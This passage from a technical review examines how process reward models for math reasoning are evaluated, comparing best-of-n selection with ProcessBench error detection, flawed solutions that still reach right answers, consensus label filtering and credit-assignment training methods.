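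Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the count on solutions whose first error is known, which would have served as a control. ProcessBench has 2,221 such solutions, and they had already run all eleven PRMs on them. For solutions with an error before the last step, they could have checked whether the scores drop at the error or stay high until the answer appears. A drop at the error would indicate step checking, even if the final score were lower still, while a drop only at the end would indicate outcome judgement. Splitting the original count by right and wrong answers would also have helped.

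*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) comes closest to this control by comparing where models report errors with where the errors occur. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, tended to report errors too late. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave the final step its lowest score in only 17.5% of solutions, about what chance would produce. A PRM can therefore report errors late without relying on the last step.

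Skywork-PRM-7B, one of the four PRMs above 40%, had an unexpected result on the same benchmark. It correctly classified 93.0% of wrong steps but only 22.7% of correct ones. It gives low scores to most steps, and its lowest scores often happen to be at the end, so it isn't accepting every step until it reaches a wrong answer.

Position alone might produce that pattern. If a PRM tends to score late steps lower because they are late, its lowest score will often fall on the final step whether or not the answer is wrong. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public reward models on 4,687 solutions, altered in ways that should leave the labels unchanged. Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM were most sensitive to position, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM were most sensitive to added steps. Two of the four models with high shares in Zhang and colleagues' count are also named Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM.

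### Selecting by the final step alone

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the final-step rule suits rollout labels best. If each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, multiplying the scores makes little sense, because they are successive estimates of the same thing. Taking the minimum would penalize a solution for an early low score even if later steps raised it. For PRMs that judge whether each step is correct, the product or the minimum should work better.

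Their own PRMs mostly fit this account. All four PRMs that they trained on rollout labels had best-of-8 accuracy 0.8 to 1.4 points higher with the final-step rule than with the product rule. In the three-label experiment, the PRMs trained on judge and human labels did no better with the final-step rule.

Two earlier papers found something similar. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that the final-step rule does not do very well for PRMs trained on PRM800K, but does much better for PRMs trained on labels like Math-Shepherd's and for models trained on both outcome and step labels. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the rule beat both the minimum and the product for a PRM trained on soft rollout labels, and attributes the difference from earlier results to those labels.

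The PRMs from other groups are less consistent. The table shows average best-of-8 accuracy on the same seven benchmarks. The last two columns, calculated here from the published scores, give the final-step rule's lead over the better of the other two rules, first on all seven benchmarks and then without MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics.

| PRM | Final step | Product | Minimum | Lead, all seven | Lead, without MMLU STEM |
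|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.6 | 64.8 | 64.6 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 65.0 | 64.2 | 64.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
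| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 62.5 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 58.9 | 62.0 | 63.0 | −4.1 | −4.1 |

The first four PRMs were trained on rollout labels. The final-step rule is best for only one of them, which Zhang and colleagues trained themselves, but it is also best for the two Skywork models. When MMLU STEM is excluded, it is best for three of the four PRMs trained on rollout labels, though its lead for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B is negligible. On MMLU STEM, it scores 5.5 points lower than the product rule for each RLHFlow model. MMLU STEM also has the most room for PRMs to differ, with 16.7 points between majority voting and pass@8.

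The EurusPRM results fit least well with the idea that the count measures outcome judgement. These two PRMs give the final step the lowest score most often, but they are the two worst selectors in the table when only that step's score is used, so their final-step scores are poor predictors of whether the answer is right. This may be because their training method divides a judgement of the whole solution among its steps, so no single score contains all of it.

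With solutions by the larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, the final-step rule is not the single best rule for any of the eleven PRMs, though it ties for best with the product rule for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. MMLU STEM again accounts for much of the difference. On its questions, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B selects the right answer 83.4% of the time with the product rule and 67.1% with the final-step rule, and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B does so 84.6% and 71.7% of the time. Without this benchmark, the choice of rule hardly matters for the four PRMs trained on rollout labels, with the final-step rule between 0.5 points worse and 0.6 points better than the best alternative.

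The Chinese benchmarks show a similar split. On CMATH, a set of elementary-school problems, the final-step and product rules are within 0.5 points of each other for all four PRMs, using solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. On a set of questions from the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, the final-step rule is 2.3 to 8.6 points worse than the product rule. Like MMLU STEM, that set includes multiple-choice questions, where the final step may contain little more than a letter, which could give a PRM less to judge. A wrong argument can also reach the right letter by luck. Neither explanation has direct support, but the results suggest that the best rule depends on the kind of problem as well as on the training labels.

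The best scoring rule also doesn't reliably indicate what a PRM has learned. In *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for language models that use several tools to answer a question, scoring each attempt by its highest step score worked best. The product rule did far worse, at 23.1%, because it favoured short attempts. Taking the maximum ignores the weakest step, but its success doesn't imply that the PRM had not learned to recognize weak steps.

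### An outcome reward model on both tests

If a PRM can select well by judging outcomes, an ORM should select well too. Zhang and colleagues tested one ORM, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B. On best-of-8, it came within 0.4 points of the best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, and beat it on four of the seven benchmarks. With the 72-billion-parameter policy model, the two scored 70.8% and 70.7%.

The ORM also led with 64 solutions per problem, at 60.5% against 59.2%, but that lead depends on very few problems. One of the six benchmarks in that test, the 2024 AIME, has 30 problems, and the ORM selected the right answer on 11 of them and the PRM on 7. On MATH500, the ORM scored 82.0%, below both the PRM's 87.8% and majority voting's 84.2%.

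The researchers ran the ORM on ProcessBench by cutting each solution off after every step and having the ORM score each partial solution separately. Its F1 was 38.9, which is 39.4 points below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's. Two models of the same size can therefore be nearly equal at selecting answers but very different at finding errors. This is the paper's clearest evidence that good selection does not require step checking.

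Four of the eleven PRMs compared learned only from rollout labels, and their F1 scores, between 26.6 and 31.5, are all below the ORM's. Among the open PRMs that other groups released, only Skywork-PRM-7B, at 42.1, scores higher than the ORM. The comparison favours the ORM because it is about nine times as large. A 7-billion-parameter ORM would have been a fairer match, but the paper does not include one.

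The ORM also fails differently from the four rollout-trained PRMs. On OlympiadBench, it locates 28.1% of errors, while they locate between 7.4% and 15.0%. On the easy GSM8K subset, it accepts only 46.1% of correct solutions, while they accept between 91.7% and 99.0%. The ORM may score unfinished solutions low just because they are unfinished, so part of its low F1 could come from using it on inputs unlike those it was trained on. If the rollout-trained PRMs worked as ORMs, their errors should be more like the ORM's.

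Case studies in *Linking Process to Outcome* offer similar evidence. Its ORM's step scores were volatile and matched the correctness of the steps poorly. The paper shows only two solutions, both from the Math-Shepherd validation data, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure it.

Training on every step can still help a PRM when only its final-step score is used to select answers. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* found that a PRM used this way selected better than an ORM, and suggests that step labels mainly helped the model learn useful internal representations of solutions. If so, "outcome-like" describes how the final score works in selection, but the step labels may still have taught the model something that outcome labels alone would not.

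### Changing the final answer

The most direct test is to change the answer and leave the reasoning alone. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse test on large reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before answering. The team built solutions with valid answers but deliberately broken reasoning, for example by shuffling the steps or removing an essential one. Nine reasoning models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and a flawed solution counted as detected if it got less than 3.

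Every model detected at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions that also had a wrong answer. When the answer was correct, the best model, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 detected 51.6% and o1 detected 25.2%. The flawed reasoning differed between the two sets, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the answer. To isolate it, the researchers took four open-weight reasoning models and replaced the internal activations from a correct answer with those from a wrong one. This often flipped the models' verdicts, which is causal evidence that the answer affects how those models judge the reasoning.

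Sun and colleagues also tested PRMs and found similar failures on the solutions with valid answers, but the activation experiment covered only the reasoning models. Its result doesn't carry over directly to PRMs, because a PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so an answer that appears only at the end cannot affect the scores of earlier steps. In a reasoning model that reads the whole solution before grading it, the answer can affect the judgement of every step.

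To test whether a PRM relies on the final answer, a researcher could take a flawed solution with a wrong answer, replace the answer with the right one, and score the last step again. The new answer no longer follows from the steps before it, so a PRM that checks reasoning should still give the last step a low score, while one that judges outcomes should raise the score sharply. Repeating this for the eleven PRMs would show how much each one relies on the answer, and rerunning best-of-8 without the final steps would show how much that reliance affects selection. Zhang and colleagues did not run either test.

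## Do flawed solutions with right answers inflate best-of-n scores?

Flawed solutions with right answers make best-of-n accuracy overstate how often the selected reasoning is sound. It is much less clear that they also make PRMs that miss errors look better than PRMs that catch them, as Zhang and colleagues argue. Such solutions are common on hard problems, and some PRMs overlook their errors. But on the only olympiad benchmark in the best-of-8 test, the PRM trained on human labels selected slightly more right answers than the one trained on rollout labels, the opposite of what their argument implies.

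### The argument

If the class-average solution miscopied a score in step 3 but still gave 84 in its last line, it would be a flawed solution with a right answer.

When a flawed solution reaches the right answer, a PRM that checks steps well gives the wrong step a low score, so it may pass over that solution and pick one with a wrong answer. A PRM that overlooks the wrong step keeps the solution and is scored as correct in best-of-n. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tolerance of flawed solutions inflates best-of-n scores, and they use this to explain why their three label sources ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. Their explanation requires flawed solutions to be common and to change which answer wins, and the second happens less often than the argument suggests.

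### How often right answers come from wrong steps

Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, randomly selected responses with right answers, checked their reasoning by hand and found wrong steps in some of them. Zheng and colleagues had already found wrong steps in some of the right-answer solutions in ProcessBench, which come from twelve models. The table gives the percentage of right-answer solutions with a wrong step.

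| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Twelve models in ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| MATH | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 43.4 | 51.8 |

Both columns rise steeply with difficulty. Zheng and colleagues saw the same rise for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the rest. The exact rates are less certain than this trend, because Zhang and colleagues give no sample size for theirs and ProcessBench's annotators had the most trouble agreeing on the olympiad labels.

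Other groups report rates in the same range. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people graded solutions to olympiad-level problems from models that were rewarded for right answers, such as DeepSeek-R1. The models got the answer right 80.1% of the time but the reasoning right only 39.7% of the time, so about half of their right answers came from flawed solutions. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found that, for models specialized in mathematics, this share levelled off at about 20% on MATH as answer accuracy rose. It used a model's scores to find the errors, so that figure depends on how good the scoring model was.

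A model that makes a wrong step may still reach the right answer by silently correcting itself or by making a second mistake that cancels the first. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) points to another route, in which the model recalls the answer and jumps to it without a valid derivation. The paper found that such failures persist in state-of-the-art models. It describes the link to memorization as only a correlation, since some answers are easy to guess.

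### Do PRMs notice the wrong steps?

ProcessBench contains 521 flawed solutions with right answers: 7 from GSM8K, 94 from MATH, 161 from OlympiadBench and 259 from Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM located the error in these solutions and averaged the four subsets equally, so one GSM8K solution moves the average by 3.6 points and one Omni-MATH solution moves it by 0.1. The table also shows the average with every solution weighted equally, calculated here from the published percentages.

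| PRM | Errors located, out of 521 | Share of all cases (%) | Published average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 342 | 65.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 290 | 55.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 174 | 33.4 | 38.2 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 112 | 21.5 | 27.4 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 110 | 21.1 | 23.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 93 | 17.9 | 26.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 86 | 16.5 | 27.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 73 | 14.0 | 13.9 |
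| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 61 | 11.7 | 9.7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 52 | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 19 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The top three models and the bottom one rank the same under either average. Skywork-PRM-7B drops the most because four of the seven GSM8K cases raise its published average a lot. The gap between the two released Qwen models grows from 4.2 to 10.0 points.

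The published averages for the PRMs in the three-label experiment are 22.2% with rollout labels, 26.2% with judge labels and 38.2% with human labels. This order is the reverse of their best-of-8 order, which Zhang and colleagues read as support for their argument. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data doesn't fit, since it is last on both measures.

A PRM can have a low figure in this table without accepting flawed solutions. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B reports an error in about half of the fully correct OlympiadBench solutions, yet it is counted as finding the error in only 9.9% of the flawed ones with right answers. The measure must therefore require the PRM to identify the exact step. A PRM that flags the wrong step is counted as missing the error but still gives the solution a low score, so its best-of-n score would not benefit from accepting flawed solutions.

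A better sign of tolerance is whether a PRM does worse at finding errors when the final answer is right. ProcessBench also has 1,700 flawed solutions with wrong answers, and the published accuracies are precise enough to calculate results for each group. Each cell gives the percentage of errors located in solutions with right answers, then in solutions with wrong answers. The table omits GSM8K because it has only seven flawed solutions with right answers.

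| PRM | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 76.6 / 73.8 | 62.7 / 69.6 | 64.5 / 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.1 / 68.0 | 48.4 / 58.0 | 56.0 / 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 50.0 / 47.6 | 31.7 / 37.0 | 28.2 / 30.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 26.6 / 47.0 | 14.3 / 19.0 | 13.1 / 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 9.6 / 20.6 | 4.3 / 8.4 | 1.2 / 5.4 |

On MATH, the PRM trained on human labels and the two released models find errors about equally well whether the final answer is right or wrong. Skywork-PRM-7B and the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels find only about half as many errors when the answer is right as when it is wrong, differences of three to four standard errors. Rollout labels could well produce this pattern, because the model that completes the rollouts can probably recover from the same mistakes as the policy model.

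This is the best evidence for Zhang and colleagues' premise that some PRMs fail to penalize errors that leave the final answer correct. The pattern is weaker on the olympiad subsets, which contain most of the flawed solutions with right answers. Skywork-PRM-7B finds few errors there, whether the final answer is right or wrong.

### When tolerance wins a point

Suppose the policy model writes two solutions to a problem. Solution A has a wrong step but the right answer, while Solution B has a wrong answer and an error that is hard to spot. The scores in this example are invented.

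| Solution | Final answer | Strict PRM | Tolerant PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| B | wrong | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

The strict PRM gives A a product of 0.02 and B a product of 0.51, so it selects B, which has the wrong answer. The tolerant PRM gives A a product of 0.73 and selects A, which has the right answer despite a flawed step. Using the minimum or final step score instead of the product leads to the same choices. The tolerant PRM gains a point in best-of-n because it misses the error in A.

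Suppose there is also a Solution C, with sound reasoning and the right answer. The strict PRM scores its steps 0.9, 0.85 and 0.9, for a product of 0.69, and therefore picks C, so both PRMs select a right answer. A strict PRM does worse than a tolerant one on a problem only if no sound solution with the right answer outranks the best wrong-answer solution.

The strict PRM in this example also missed the error in B. If it had caught that error, A and B would both have had low scores, and small differences between them would have decided the choice. So even a perfect step checker can pick a wrong answer when every right-answer solution is flawed, because its scores don't reliably favor A, while those of a PRM that predicts final answers tend to.

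How often does a problem have right answers but no sound solution? If a share φ of right-answer solutions is flawed, and flaws occur independently, the chance that all k right-answer solutions to a problem are flawed is

φᵏ

With the OlympiadBench rate of 27.4%, the chance that every right-answer solution is flawed is 27% with one right answer, 7.5% with two and 0.6% with four. With the Omni-MATH rate of 43.4%, it is 43%, 19% and 3.5%. These figures assume that flaws are independent, which is probably too optimistic because a policy model may take the same shortcut each time. In the extreme case where the right-answer solutions to a problem are either all flawed or all sound, the chance stays at φ however many there are. The true chance should lie between these two cases, so tolerating flawed solutions can raise the score mainly on hard problems with only one or two right answers among the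 eight.

Tolerance can also hurt answer selection, since a PRM that misses errors in right-answer solutions may miss them in wrong-answer ones. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data marks nearly every step as correct, and it selected answers worst of the four PRMs in the label comparison. Tolerance helps selection when the PRM gives low scores only to errors that change the answer, which amounts to predicting the outcome.

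If the PRM trained on rollout labels led the one trained on human labels because it tolerates flawed solutions, its lead should grow with the share of right-answer solutions that are flawed. The lead was 0.1 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH, but on OlympiadBench, where 27.4% of right-answer solutions are flawed, the PRM trained on human labels led by 0.4 points. Omni-MATH, which has the highest share, was not part of the best-of-8 test.

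This result is not decisive. A difference of 0.4 points is well within chance, and the PRM trained on human labels is much better at olympiad problems generally, which could hide any points it loses by being strict. Most of the lead from training on rollout labels came from Minerva Math, and Zhang and colleagues did not annotate solutions to that benchmark. Flawed solutions with right answers may be common there, or on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU STEM, but the published data are not enough to tell.

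The comparison of eleven PRMs also gives the argument little support. The rank correlation between the share of the 521 errors a PRM locates and its best-of-8 accuracy under the product rule is 0.36 for all eleven and −0.19 without the two released Qwen models. Both should be clearly negative if tolerance were a major source of best-of-n accuracy, but with so few PRMs, neither is distinguishable from zero.

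### Two meanings of "inflated"

A PRM with a best-of-n accuracy of 65.9% selected the right answer to 65.9% of the problems, averaged over the benchmarks, so someone who only needs answers has no reason to discount the score.

The same figure overstates how often the PRM selected sound reasoning. Suppose the PRM trained on rollout labels chooses among solutions with right answers independently of whether their reasoning is sound, so that the ones it selects are flawed as often as random ones. Its 97.0% on GSM8K would then correspond to roughly 92.1% of problems solved soundly, its 87.6% on MATH to 77.2%, and its 43.6% on OlympiadBench to 31.7%. The actual figures could be higher if the PRM avoids some flawed solutions, or lower if only flawed solutions reach the answer on many of the problems it gets right.

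This kind of overstatement affects every PRM, so it changes their ranking only if they differ in the share of flawed solutions they select. For example, suppose one PRM selects the right answer on 44% of problems and 27% of those solutions are flawed, while another selects the right answer on 43% but only 10% are flawed. The first has sound solutions to 32% of problems and the second to 39%. Best-of-n ranks the first PRM higher, although the second is clearly better for a reader who needs sound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' claim of inflation is strongest as a claim about ranking, but it then depends on how often each PRM selects flawed solutions, which they did not measure. They annotated a random sample of right-answer responses, not the ones their PRMs chose.

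### What happens when people grade the selected solutions

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, graded selected solutions by hand. Most of their best-of-n tests used an ORM, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, to choose among up to 256 solutions to each of 90 AIME problems. The annotators looked for leaps in reasoning and for logical, calculation and conceptual errors, but could ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer. Accuracy rose with n whether they counted all correct answers or only those with sound reasoning, but the gap between the two measures persisted. The same happened when a Skywork PRM guided a search on 100 MATH problems.

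*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* gives a general reason to expect this. The verifiers it studies, like Agrawal and colleagues' accept-or-reject model, sometimes accept bad solutions, which limits accuracy no matter how many samples are drawn. A final-answer check has the same flaw when the goal is sound reasoning, because it accepts flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

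Grading the reasoning as well as the answer can change how models rank. The policy models Wang and colleagues tested included Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning (RL) on final answers alone. With 256 samples, the RL model got 30.0% of the 90 AIME problems right and the Instruct model 27.8%, but 25.9% of the RL model's right answers had flawed solutions, compared with 16.0% of the Instruct model's. That is 27 right answers with 7 flawed against 25 with 4 flawed, so the RL model leads by two problems on answers alone but trails by one, 20 to 21, when flawed solutions are excluded. These counts are small, and the comparison is between policy models, not PRMs.

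Flawed solutions with right answers inflate pass@n, the upper limit for best-of-n, even more than they inflate best-of-n itself. Wang and colleagues found a large gap between the two scores when they counted right answers, and a smaller one when they counted only sound solutions. Some of the apparent room for improvement therefore comes from problems whose only right answers rest on bad reasoning. We should not expect a PRM meant to check reasoning to select those answers.

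Selection by a reward model can also make the reasoning sounder. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) reports that reranking a fine-tuned model's solutions cut its final-answer error from 22.3% to below 15% and its reasoning error from 11.4% to below 5%. These were easier problems, where most right answers already come from sound solutions. On such problems, selecting for better answers seems to select for better reasoning too.

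Neither of these two studies compares PRMs trained on different labels, so the explanation for the reversal remains untested. Annotators could test it on the Minerva Math problems, at most 33, where the PRM trained on rollout labels succeeded and the one trained on human labels failed. They would grade the solutions that the PRM trained on rollout labels selected. If tolerance explains its lead, most of these solutions should contain a wrong step that the PRM trained on human labels scored low. If most are sound, the PRM trained on human labels failed to recognize good solutions.

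## Can one model do well on both tests?

One model can do well on both tests. The two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released lead their eleven-model comparison on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench. A 4-billion-parameter model from September 2026 has an F1 of 85.2 and also selects answers much better than majority voting. When researchers improve the training of a single base model, both scores usually rise, though best-of-n accuracy rises far less than F1. The scores can diverge when a model learns to predict final answers without checking the steps.

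### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues trained their released PRMs only on solutions where two labelling methods agreed about the first error. They treated each solution as follows:

1. Rollouts predict an error at the first step from which all eight completions fail, or no error if there is no such step.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads the same solution paragraph by paragraph, recalculates where necessary and stops at the first error it finds.
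3. If the two predictions match, the solution and its labels go into the training set. If not, the researchers discard the solution.

Suppose the completer repairs the miscopied score in the class-average solution in one of eight attempts from step 3 and in none from step 4. The rollouts then place the error at step 4 and the judge places it at step 3, so the solution is discarded. It is also discarded if every completion from a correct step fails and the judge finds nothing wrong with that step. A wrong label survives only if both methods make the same mistake, for example when the completer repairs an error that the judge overlooks.

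An example with invented numbers shows how much this can help. A five-step solution has six possible verdicts, one for each step and one for "no error". Suppose each method is right 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the five wrong verdicts. Both are right on 36% of solutions, and they agree on the same wrong verdict on 0.4 × 0.4 / 5 = 3.2%. The filter therefore keeps 39% of the solutions, and 92% of those have the right label. The real figure is probably lower, because both methods tend to fail on the same hard solutions, which makes their mistakes less independent.

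About 40% of the 860,000 samples from the three-label experiment, or roughly 344,000, passed the filter. The PRM trained on them had a much higher F1 than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about the same as the one trained on all the judge labels (46.5). Best-of-8 accuracy hardly differed among the three. Zhang and colleagues count this as a gain in data efficiency, which is true of the training run, but labelling takes more work because both methods have to process all 860,000 samples before the filter can discard any.

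### What the released models show

For the released models, Zhang and colleagues started from about 500,000 problems, each with six to eight solutions from Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues put the training set of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 1.5 million, so it is probably the hard-label PRM from the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues' filter cut three million samples to 1.5 million. If so, the filter raised F1 from 40.2 to 73.5 and best-of-8 accuracy from 65.5% to 67.6%.

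That is a gain of 33 points in F1, compared with about six in the smaller experiment. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The smaller set contained only solutions by Qwen2-Math models, and after filtering it was less than a quarter of the size of the larger set, so variety and quantity may both have mattered.

The released models show that there is no strict trade-off between selecting answers and detecting errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beats the best selector in the three-label experiment by 1.7 points on best-of-8 and the best error detector by 17.0 points on F1. All of these PRMs started from the same base model.

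A large part of the result could still come from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The judge was also evaluated on both tests, so its scores can be compared with those of the PRMs trained on its labels.

| Model | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judging step by step | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, comparing solutions in pairs | 66.6 | – |
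| 7B PRM, judge labels only (860,000 samples) | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |

The PRM trained on judge labels alone is 14.7 points worse than the judge at finding errors, as one might expect of a model trained to imitate it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is 12.3 points better than the judge, despite being about a tenth of its size. Its advantage comes entirely from locating errors. On Omni-MATH it locates 55.2% of them, compared with the judge's 36.6%, but it accepts fewer correct solutions (83.0% against 90.9%). A model can surpass the judge that labeled its training data if the judge's mistakes are inconsistent or if many of them are removed before training, which is the filter's purpose.

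Zhang and colleagues did not train a PRM on judge labels alone at the larger scale, so it remains unknown how much the rollouts contributed. Rollouts do not seem necessary for scores at this level. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* lists UniversalPRM-7B, with an F1 of 74.3, as trained on labels from stronger models without rollouts. In the same comparison, every previously published PRM with an F1 above 60 learned at least partly from a stronger language model.

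The released 7B model's lead on answer selection depends on the solutions it chooses from. On solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, it scored 69.9% in best-of-8, just below majority voting at 70.2%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a 7-billion-parameter PRM struggles to supervise a 72-billion-parameter policy model. The benchmark scores suggest a narrower problem, because the PRM trails majority voting by 8.5 points on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU STEM but leads it by 1.0 point on average on the other six benchmarks. On those six, it also matches the released 72-billion-parameter PRM on average.

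With 64 solutions per problem from the 7-billion-parameter policy model, the smaller PRM again fell just short of majority voting, at 56.1% against 56.3%. The deficit came from the 2023 AMC, a school competition, where the PRM was 10 points behind. Scores on that benchmark move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems and a gap of four. On the other five benchmarks, the PRM led by an average of 1.7 points. In these tests, a PRM with a high F1 usually helps with selection, but the gain is so small that one unsuitable benchmark can cancel it.

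### When one label has to cover every step

A PRM trained only on final answers could easily learn nothing about individual steps. The last step's score depends on the whole solution, so the model can meet the training objective with that score alone, regardless of how it scores the earlier steps.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes an experiment in which a process reward model turned into an ORM. The researchers trained the model to output, for each step, the probability that the solution contains an error up to that point. Because one bad step makes a solution wrong, they took the highest of these probabilities as the prediction for the whole solution and compared it with whether the final answer was wrong. On 1,024 solutions with wrong answers, the trained model's average error probability stayed near zero until the last step, where it rose sharply. Its F1 on the MATH subset of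 ProcessBench improved early in training and then collapsed.

The paper's method, learnable credit assignment, replaces the maximum with a weighted average. If pₜ is the error probability at step t, the prediction for the whole solution is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_Tp_T, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Steps with higher predicted error probabilities get more weight, but every step gets some. A small temperature α brings the weighted sum close to the maximum, and a large one brings it close to a plain average. Suppose the model gives the five steps of the class-average solution error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The maximum is 0.90 and the plain average is 0.58. The weighted sum is 0.89 with α = 0.2 and 0.72 with α = 1.

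When a solution has a wrong answer, training raises this sum, and each step's probability moves in proportion to its weight. The researchers treat the weights as constants during each update. Otherwise, a step that already looked suspicious would get an extra push and an early wrong guess would reinforce itself. Treating the weights as constants raised F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the correct step labels uniquely minimize the training objective if α is small enough. The main experiments use α = 1, which gave the best F1 on the MATH subset but may be too large for the proof to apply. At that value, a step with an error probability of 1 gets only 2.7 times the weight of a step with a probability of 0, so the method is closer to averaging over the steps than to picking out the one most likely to be wrong.

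The researchers trained six methods on the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with problems from the Math-Shepherd data. The best-of-n column is the average of nine MATH500 results, from three policy models each tested with 8, 32 and 64 solutions per problem.

| Method | ProcessBench F1 | Average best-of-n accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable credit assignment | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0 |
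| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| MathShepherd | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| Majority voting | – | 50.2 |

Learnable credit assignment ranks first on both tests, so its two scores improved together. Among the other five methods, SCAN and MathShepherd, which learn mostly from hard rollout labels, are the best at selecting answers and the worst at finding errors. The rank correlation between the two scores, calculated here, is −0.5 for those five methods and 0.14 for all six. The scoring rule may contribute to this pattern, because the researchers used the product for some methods and the minimum for others.

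The new method's lead in selection is also small. Averaged over the three policy models, it scores 51.1% with eight solutions per problem, about the same as SCAN's 51.2%. It leads only with more solutions, scoring 58.2% against SCAN's 56.4% at 64.

An F1 of 40.2 is far below the 56.5 of the PRM trained on human labels, but the method may not be the main limitation. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B as the base model, the researchers trained on PRM800K solutions using only one label per solution, which recorded whether it contained any error. The model reached an F1 of 64.3, close to that of a PRM trained on the step labels. The solution labels came from human checks of every step, so a flawed solution with a right answer counted as wrong, whereas final-answer labels would count it as correct.

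To see how much that matters, the researchers replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labelled correct. F1 fell only to 62.0, so flawed solutions with right answers seem to account for a small part of the gap between 40.2 and 64.3. The base model and the training solutions probably account for more. SCAN's F1 was 29.1 in this comparison, but 56.8 when Ding and colleagues trained it on their own solutions with the same base model.

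### Reward models as value functions

Nikulkov (April 2026) makes a reward model's intermediate scores meaningful by requiring each of them to predict the final one. Developers usually train such a model on pairs of responses, using only its score after the last token (a token is a word or part of a word). Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modeling, adds two penalties to that objective. If rₖ is the score after token k and r_K is the score after the last token, the penalties are

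lookahead: Σₖ (rₖ − r_K)²

smoothness: Σₖ (rₖ − rₖ₊₁)²

In both cases, the later score is a fixed target, so the earlier score moves towards it. The lookahead penalty is smallest when each score equals the expected final score given the text so far, so it trains the model to be a value function.

In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 where 8 belongs. The score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as later numbers turn out right. A standard reward model's scores on the same response are mostly noise.

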